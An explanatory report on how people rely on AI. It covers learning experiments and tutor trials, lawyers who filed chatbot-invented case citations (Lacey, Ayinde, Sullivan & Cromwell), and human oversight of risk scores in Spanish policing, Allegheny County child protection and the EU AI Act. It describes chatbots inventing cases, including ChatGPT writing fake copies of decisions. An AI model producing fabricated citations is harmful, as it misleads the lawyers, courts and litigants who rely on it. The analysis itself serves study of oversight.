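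Yao's own study followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, people whose practice looked AI-assisted, because they solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer quick retries, improved slightly more slowly. There was no clear sign of this among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had selected people who used AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. Yao could only infer who was using AI, so the findings are suggestive and do not measure AI's effect on learning.

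### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether using AI makes people give up sooner once it is taken away. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, a randomly chosen group first solved problems with a GPT-5 assistant. The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so anyone in this group could get an answer by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip a problem at any time, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer cost them money.

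The table shows the results for the last three problems, after the researchers had excluded people who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | People | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

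The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

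So there is good evidence that people did worse just after losing the AI, but weaker evidence that they gave up sooner. They may have skipped problems simply because they saw no point in working out three more by hand for the same fee after the AI had solved a dozen for them, rather than because they had become less persistent. They might have felt differently the next day. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long either effect lasts.

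These experiments help answer the question that the Turkish one left open. The assistant had the correct solutions, yet people still did worse without it afterwards, so the harm can occur even without wrong answers from the AI.

In the second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But the 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had practised without help, so the AI can't explain the difference. The people who chose not to use it were evidently better at fractions, or more determined, than the average participant, and the three easy problems at the start had not revealed this. The same kind of difference could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for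 answers.

Some evidence covers longer periods. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 people, where those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also cites records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. This fits the experiments, although other things also changed over those years.

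### Telling learners how much they have handed over

GPT Tutor protected pupils by withholding answers. In August 2026, researchers in Munich tried leaving the answers available and telling learners what they were giving up by asking for them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 704 adults in Britain, who practised on ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default but gave the full answer to anyone who explicitly asked.

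After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time. The message never told them to ask for less help. A chart showed how much of the working they had done themselves.

A second group had a points scheme. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for nothing more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer. A third group had both the messages and the points scheme, a fourth had the assistant with neither, and a fifth had no AI.

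The messages made people less likely to request a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and more likely to solve a test problem (1.51). People who saw the messages requested full answers on about 12% of the practice problems, compared with 17% for those who did not, and solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60%. The effects look larger as odds ratios because these estimate the change for a given person, and people differed greatly in how often they asked for answers.

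Both results are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test problems, so both include 1, which means no effect. Maier and colleagues called the results significant because they had chosen in advance to use one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, both results would have narrowly missed significance.

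The messages seem to have interrupted a habit of requesting full answers. About as many people requested at least one full answer with the messages (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). But after requesting one, people with the messages requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without them. The messages did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores.

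The points scheme had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test results. It made people ask for less help overall, so it probably discouraged some useful questions along with the harmful ones. These results don't show that incentives in general are useless, because the points were worth no money. The puzzle solvers who became more careful about wrong advice had received both pay and immediate feedback.

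People who had the assistant without messages or the points scheme solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for a full answer had already limited the damage. Fewer than 40% of these participants ever did so, while most of Liu's participants used the AI mainly for answers. This explanation is plausible, but the Munich participants also knew they would be tested without AI, while Liu's did not know when they would lose the assistant. The warning about the test may have limited the damage as much as the assistant's design did.

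### Withholding answers or informing the learner

Learners with GPT Tutor matched the textbook group in the exam, and learners who saw the Munich messages matched the group without AI. Both designs therefore seem to avoid a loss in learning, but so far neither has taught people more than practising without AI.

Withholding answers works even on pupils who don't care whether they learn, but they can open another chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which users got around such restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. A pupil who doesn't understand the hint may need to see a worked example before trying again. A general-purpose chatbot also can't easily tell a pupil who should practise fractions from a caterer who just needs to scale a recipe.

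Informing the user avoids these problems, since a learner who is stuck can still get the answer. But it only works if the learner wants to learn. A teenager with three worksheets due the next morning may know that the AI did them all and still hand them in. The Munich participants saw at most ten messages in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether people would start ignoring the messages after a month.

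Beginners may also not know what to do with the information. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some received specific directions for improving their work and others received only prompts to reflect on it. Students given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work. When an assistant tells a pupil that it chose the method for the last five problems, the message is more useful if the assistant also provides a sixth problem and offers to check the pupil's choice of method.

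Maier and colleagues similarly recommend putting buttons such as "Check my attempt" and "Explain this step" next to each exercise, so that the learner does the work and the AI comments on it, much as AI Consult comments on a clinician's notes in Nairobi. In one experiment that Fan cites, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Empathy is a different kind of skill from arithmetic, but the result shows that an AI can teach without doing the task itself.

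### AI tutors in ordinary schools

Two field trials published in 2026 tested tutors that mostly withhold answers, and ran for weeks or years instead of a single session. A tutor produced a sizeable gain in Sierra Leone. The gain in Tennessee was small, and the AI may have contributed little to it.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone of 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. A random half of the classes used Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. This mode of Google's Gemini chatbot asks questions more than it gives answers, and only 2.1% of its messages contained a direct solution. Pupils in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile.

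Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in eight weeks. They are comparing it with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, and their figures imply that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The interval is also wide, so the true effect could be very small.

Teachers set the goal of each lesson and wrote opening questions for the pupils to put to Gemini. Pupils then worked in pairs at a shared device, and afterwards the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions that only asked for a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Pupils may have learned to use Gemini better, or found that asking it for solutions didn't help.

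The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package, including working in pairs and discussing the results, which might have helped even without AI. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as being as essential as Gemini's.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied low-performing pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. During daily remedial sessions, pupils in the AI group used Khan Academy, a website with maths lessons and exercises, with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the researchers had configured to coach and not to give answers. These pupils gained between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, according to the abstract, which is similar to the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

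One explanation in *One Click Away* is that pupils seldom used the tutor, and rarely had a real mathematical conversation with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasises a larger figure, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. Khan founded Khan Academy, though it had no part in the trial. The larger figure is for pupils who kept up with the programme as a whole, so it is not evidence that the AI tutor added anything.

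Low use is common. LA School Report mentions another AI tutoring programme that expected pupils to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. At five minutes a week, a pupil would spend three hours with the tutor in a 36-week school year. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours in eight weeks, because the teacher had made the tutor part of the lesson.

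Teacher involvement could therefore well explain the different results, but so could other differences between the trials. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so a patient tutor may add more there than in an American school. The pupils also differed. In Sierra Leone, those who were already good at maths gained most. The trial's estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average and only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it. The latter is close to what the low-performing pupils in Tennessee gained. A trial that gave every class the same tutor, and chose at random which teachers would build lessons around it, could show how much teacher involvement matters and whether it helps weaker pupils.

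## Lawyers who filed invented citations: what personal responsibility does and does not prevent

A lawyer who files a chatbot's wrong answer with a court can lose money, clients or the right to practise. In the model that Bansal and colleagues used, a heavier penalty for mistakes makes a rational person accept less advice, so we would expect lawyers to use AI carefully. Court cases can test that expectation, because lawyers had a duty to check their filings before AI existed. A lawyer who presents a document to a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law.

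Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually with the name of the case and the volume and page where it appears. An LLM can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never happened, an error often called a hallucination.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would warn other lawyers off, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison,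 2025).

### What the count of cases includes

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 60% of them date from 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI, but the fall may shrink as he finds more decisions from recent months.

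Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention. It includes warnings as well as punishments, so 2,334 is not the number of people courts have sanctioned.

Most people who file invented citations are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

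People who represent themselves in court have a strong reason to be careful, because they could lose their own case. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that many of them have no access to commercial legal databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. A personal stake does little to prevent invented citations when someone doesn't know a check is needed or can't carry it out. Lawyers are a better test of personal responsibility because they have the training and usually the tools to check citations.

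### How a brief passed through two firms unchecked

The sanctions order and sworn statements in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) describe in unusual detail how lawyers missed false citations. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented the plaintiff, who was suing an insurer. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to settle disputes over evidence. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for a short brief on which documents the insurer could keep confidential.

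A partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, due to start on 14 April, and had no time to write a full draft. He put together an outline using three AI tools: CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both products for lawyers, and Google's Gemini. On 9 April he emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. He already knew of the California State Bar's guidance on AI and understood his duty to double-check AI's sources.

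An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline, which he believed somebody had already checked. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. A K&L Gates partner read the draft and commented on its general approach. He presumed that Ellis George, which had agreed to finalise and file the brief, would check the citations. The Ellis George partner assumed that someone had already checked them, but nobody had.

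Wilner received the brief on 14 April and found it persuasive enough to look up the cases. He could not confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. That same day they sent a new version that removed the two bad citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The associate's covering email thanked Wilner for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

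About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner threw out the plaintiff's briefs, denied her the documents she had asked for and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the episode "a collective debacle" but did not penalise any individual lawyer, partly because their apologies were sincere.

K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed training, and neither of the two K&L Gates lawyers had access. This safeguard did not help, because the AI's work arrived in an email from a trusted colleague at another firm. The opposing side could not catch the errors in advance either, since both sides filed their briefs at the same time. Wilner wrote that he had come close to including the invented material in a judicial order.

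### Making managers responsible

A month later, the High Court in London considered who should answer for such failures besides the person who wrote the document. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a pupil barrister, still in training, had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She denied using AI for research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

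Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, did not check barristers' citations. Its staff had not considered that a barrister might cite a case that didn't exist. The pupil said nobody had reviewed her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers (the group of barristers she worked with) disputed her account of her supervision. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

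The High Court noted that there was "no shortage" of professional guidance on AI. It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from leaders such as heads of chambers and managing partners of law firms. These measures must ensure that every lawyer understands and complies with their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court will ask whether the leaders have taken them.

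The judgment also lists what courts can do to the lawyer responsible, from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator or the police. Contempt of court, which can mean two years in prison, requires the lawyer to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. A lawyer who sincerely trusts a chatbot and forgets to check is therefore unlikely to be found in contempt.

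A case from 2026 shows that a firm's good rules may not prevent false citations. On 9 April, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court with false citations and quotations, some of them from AI. Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm in the case, pointed out the errors. In a letter of apology to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) said that its lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI, in which they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also requires them to check every citation that AI supplies. The lawyers on this motion had not followed the policy, and a separate citation review, which applies whether or not anyone has used AI, had also missed the errors. The firm corrected about 20 paragraphs of the motion and attributed some of the mistakes to people rather than AI.

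The letter does not say who skipped the check or why, and the firm declined to comment further, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). One failure doesn't show that the policy was useless, because it may have prevented many errors that nobody outside the firm heard about.

### Why nobody looks up the case

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists by typing the citation into a legal database, which takes a few minutes. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that the early offenders often said they had not known AI could invent cases, or had thought of it as a database like Westlaw. That excuse doesn't apply to the partner in *Lacey*, who knew the guidance, or to Sullivan & Cromwell, which had trained its lawyers.

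One reason is that false citations look right. Readers normally take a case name, volume and page number as a sign that the writer has looked up the case. The legal point may also be correct. In *Lacey*, the lawyers found that most of the invented quotations stated the law more or less accurately, so an experienced lawyer reading the draft would have recognised the rule and had little reason to doubt the source.

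Better models make errors rarer, which can make checking feel pointless. Liu and colleagues, who are at Princeton, gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The figure fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At a rate of 1.23%, a lawyer has a 54% chance of checking 50 citations without finding a single false one, and may well conclude that the tool is safe. Yet a brief with 27 citations, like the one in *Lacey*, would still have a 28% chance of containing at least one. At 6.57%, the chance is 84%. (Both figures assume that errors occur independently.)

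Checking 27 citations at five minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, and reading each case closely enough to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. The Ellis George partner used AI because he was short of time, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the general point that checking can use up the hours that AI saved.

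Divided responsibility weakens the effect of a penalty. The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile can show by how much. Suppose the lawyer believes that a colleague will catch any error with probability r. With the other symbols as before, the cost of checking, v, must then satisfy

v < (1 − r)q[h(1 + β) − λ]

With the values from the earlier example and no colleague to rely on, raising the penalty β from 1 to 9 increases the limit on v from 0.12 to 0.72. But if the lawyer thinks there is an 83% chance that a colleague will catch the error, the limit falls back to 0.12. Expecting a colleague to catch the error can cancel the whole effect of a much heavier penalty. In *Lacey*, three lawyers each had a mistaken belief of this kind.

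### Trust in products made for lawyers

There is more reason to trust specialist products than a general chatbot, because many of them search real legal documents and give the results to the model before it answers. But a Stanford study published in 2025 still found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products of this kind, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products have since changed, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. They are also not comparable with the Princeton percentages, which count only citations to cases that don't exist or have the wrong name. A tool that searches real documents can cite a real case and still misreport what the court decided.

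The Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT, not the specialist products, so their results can't update the Stanford figures. Court cases show only that the problem persists. Vaquill reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted suppliers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

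Some lawyers may cite AI output without having decided to use AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (November 2026), a blog post, quoted a report in *The Guardian* about a senior English prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. *The Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. A rule to check every citation, whatever its origin, would catch such an error, but a firm's list of approved AI tools would not.

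### Five remedies

The table applies five remedies to *Lacey* and shows what each would have needed in order to work.

| Remedy | What it would have needed in *Lacey* |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | A partner busy with another trial had to think of the risk to himself |
| A certificate to the court | Whoever signed had to ask who had checked the citations, instead of assuming |
| Professional guidance | The partner had to act on guidance he already knew |
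| A named checker | One person had to look up all 27 citations, including those from the outline |
| Software that links claims to sources | The links had to survive copying from tool to outline to brief, and someone had to open them |

Several judges have raised penalties because they believed milder ones had not deterred lawyers. The growing number of cases is consistent with that belief but doesn't prove it, because the number depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain a false citation, and what share of the false citations a court notices and records. If AI use grew fivefold while sanctions halved the share of filings with errors, and courts caught the same share of false citations, the number of cases would still rise two and a half times. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so nobody can calculate the error rate or tell whether sanctions have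 lowered it.

Sanctions may have more influence on what lawyers do after somebody finds an error. Vaquill notes that two federal appeals courts said in 2026 that they would probably, or might, have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. One of these courts fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. But openness does not guarantee a proper correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI, then filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyers in *Lacey* likewise removed only the errors the judge had found.

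Some federal judges require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have verified the results, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should confirm that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate in its own cases but decided against it. A certificate is a timely reminder, but lawyers already make much the same promise when they sign a filing, and neither step will stop a lawyer who mistakenly believes that a colleague has checked the citations.

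The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative AI. It tells managers to set clear policies and says that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. That standard is sensible for a summary of meeting notes, but it gives a lawyer who trusts a specialist product a reason to check its citations less.

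Giving one named person the job of looking up every citation would directly address the assumption that somebody else has done it. In the formula, this brings r close to zero for that person. After *Ayinde*, the head of Haringey Law Centre told his colleagues to check all citations from barristers, though he does not seem to have named one person to do it. The failed review at Sullivan & Cromwell shows that a firm can have a checking procedure that nobody carries out properly. A firm could ask the checker to save a copy of the cited page from a legal database for each citation, which would be hard to do for a case that doesn't exist.

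**Software** is the only one of the five with measured results, and they concern the software, not the lawyers who use it. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them using a free database of court decisions. An agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but 59% of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 24% of its warnings were false alarms. Most of the models found over 80% of the non-existent cases. They did much worse on wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

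About a quarter of the citations in this test were false. If only one in a hundred were false, roughly nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms, judging by Claude Code's figures, and lawyers might learn to dismiss them. A simpler program that only looks up whether each case exists should raise fewer false alarms, provided that its database is complete. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, that compare citations with real court records. Someone still has to read the passage behind each claim, but software that links the claim to the passage makes this check easier. In the laboratory, explanations helped only when they made checking easier.

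None of these sources reports a study comparing errors in filings with and without one of the remedies. Courts could run such a study without knowing who uses AI. Each month, a clerk could check every citation in a random sample of all filings and record the share of filings that cite a case that doesn't exist. If some courts then introduced a certificate and others did not, the difference in that share would show whether the certificate helped.

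## Risk scores in police and child-protection work, and the legal duty of human oversight

An official who reviews a risk score can't check it the way a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, because the score forecasts what somebody may do over the coming months. Later events don't settle whether the score was right either. An attack on a woman with a low score doesn't prove the score wrong, because a low risk is not zero.

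Public authorities often defend risk scores by pointing out that an official can overrule them. Lawyers call this human oversight, meaning that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Police in Spain and child-protection staff in Pennsylvania can both overrule risk scores, though under different rules, and EU law is making human oversight a duty.

### VioGén: officers may raise a score but not lower it

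Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to keep track of women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner and to assess how much danger each is in. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million assessments, according to Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry department that issued the current protocol. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) puts the number of active cases at around 60,000 at any one time.

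For the first assessment, police officers fill in a questionnaire called the VPR after trying to check the woman's account with witnesses, relatives, documents and the accused man. The questionnaire covers current and past violence, the man, the woman, any children in her care and other aggravating circumstances. Officers mark each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known". They must complete an assessment before she leaves the police station, and they have up to 72 hours to finalise it.

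A formula then assigns one of four risk levels. Each level determines the protective measures the police must carry out and the deadline for reassessing the case on a second form, the VPER. The table gives the deadlines that apply after the first reassessment if nothing new has happened.

| Risk level | Next assessment due within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
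| Low | 60 days if a court measure is in force, otherwise 90 |

Officers may raise the risk level if they have evidence the questionnaire doesn't capture and think the woman needs more protection. They may not lower it, so it falls only when a later assessment produces a lower result. However, they can stop monitoring a low-risk case with no court measures in force if they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

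*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the power to raise scores as a safeguard against bad data, since ambiguous questions or a badly timed interview could make the danger look smaller than it is. But the officers who answer the questionnaire also review the score, so if they never learn about an earlier threat, both the score and their review will miss it.

A Spanish case in which human reviewers made a risk assessment worse shows why it may be sensible to forbid downgrades. In September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry because the Civil Guard had poorly protected a woman who had reported her husband. As del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts, the algorithm had rated her risk as "low", and the officers recorded it one level lower, as "not appreciated", without making further inquiries.

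The current version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished that bottom level, one of the five listed in the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*. According to the new protocol, the old label seemed to mean there was no risk, although some women given it were later attacked, in some cases seriously. Such women are now classed as low-risk. The protocol also merges several earlier sets of instructions, including rules for extra supervision before officers close complex cases. It states that the system does not use machine learning and that its cut-off points do not change as it operates.

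### The 95% figure

Police accepted VioGén's risk scores about 95% of the time, according to Spanish officials cited by *The New York Times* in July 2024. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, had given the same figure in an external audit in 2022. People who argue that officers defer to VioGén often quote this figure. Both reports predate VioGén-2, so they don't show how often officers keep its scores.

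A high acceptance rate alone does not prove overreliance. With the symbols from the earlier formula for team accuracy, the acceptance rate, A, is

A = pa + (1 − p)b

where p is the share of scores that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong scores that officers accept. Suppose that 95% of scores are right. Officers who accept every right score and reject every wrong one will have an acceptance rate of 95%. So will officers who overrule one score in 20 at random, without reading the file. The first group relies on the system perfectly and the second contributes nothing, but the published figure would be the same for both.

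VioGén's rules make the figure even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to keep it, and the records presumably count this as acceptance. Suppose officers would independently choose the same level in 85 cases out of 100, a lower one in ten and a higher one in five. They would disagree with the formula in 15 cases but could overrule it in only five, so the acceptance rate would again be 95%. Officers can also redo the questionnaire before they finalise it, so someone who dislikes the result could change a doubtful answer from "not known" to "yes", and the new score would need no override.

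The ministry could get better evidence by having a second officer assess a random sample of cases without seeing the score. If the second officers often chose a higher level than the formula, but the first officers had rarely raised it, that would suggest seeing the score discourages officers from disagreeing with it. It would not prove who was right about the danger. Comparing later attacks would not prove that either, because women at higher levels get more protection, which may prevent the predicted attacks.

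### Allegheny County: a fault that produced wrong scores

Researchers have better evidence about Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, because its software displayed wrong scores for a time. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records, such as those of earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services, to estimate for each child the risk of another call and the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20.

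If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool ignored parts of a family's history. Some information had also changed after the call, which caused further mismatches. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

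| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the mandatory label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

The tool changed which families the county investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45%. Screeners were less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong. The difference was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among cases that displayed a score from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even one more than 12 points too low.

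These findings are encouraging, but "wrong" here means only that the software had miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked what social workers did after an investigation. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' choices. However, the researchers had this outcome only for families the county investigated, so they couldn't tell how many children in danger the screeners missed.

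The screeners did not correct every error, and still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation. Some of those investigations may have been warranted, since a correct score of 17 is also high, but the label may have caused others that were unnecessary. Except at the top of the scale, screeners were not noticeably less likely to send families for investigation when their scores were too high.

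### Why the screeners disagreed with the wrong scores

The most convincing explanation is that screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. If the tool had counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, the screener could still see them there. This also fits the weaker response to scores that were too high. An earlier referral is a clear reason to investigate, but a file with nothing alarming in it may not reassure someone who has just seen a high score.

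The screeners didn't need to notice the fault to do this. They had made these decisions for years without a score, and if they kept giving weight to the call and the records, their choices would follow the correct score more closely than the wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The data end in 2017, which is too early to tell, but the evidence on learners who use AI gives some reason for concern.

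Time may have mattered too. Screeners can check the records only if they have a few minutes to do it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues mention time to inspect the data as part of the explanation. But they did not measure how long screeners spent on each case or compare busy days with quiet ones, so for now this is only plausible.

The evidence on authority is more mixed. Screeners could ignore most scores without asking anyone, but they needed a supervisor's approval to override the mandatory label. They still decided against investigating about a third of the cases with that label. The approval rule may have discouraged some disagreement, since investigations of the highest-risk group rose by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived, but the higher scores alone could have caused that rise.

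Nobody measured whether screeners worried about blame. If a screener closes a case with a high score and the child is later hurt, the file will show that a person overruled the software, which should make screeners reluctant to override high scores. The supervisor's approval might reduce this fear, because two people share the responsibility. In Spain the incentives differ, because an officer who raises a score commits the police to extra work, while one who keeps it can say that the formula made the assessment. An authority could test the effect of blame by changing who signs for overrides in randomly chosen offices, without changing the software or the caseload.

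De-Arteaga and colleagues list the other information, the time and the earlier training as likely influences, but the study can't separate their effects. They add that the tool showed a score without explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or screeners might have decided from it that they no longer needed to open the records.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* concludes that VioGén is likely to be high-risk. This could be disputed, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and the Spanish protocol stresses that VioGén does not learn. But the formula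 combines risk factors that researchers have linked to repeated violence, so it seems to be based on statistics as well as human rules.

Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider (the organisation that develops a system) designs it. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

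VioGén's one-way rule is in tension with Article 14, because an officer can't lower a risk level that is too high. But Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Spain could argue that a ban on downgrades is appropriate when a mistake could lead to a woman's death.

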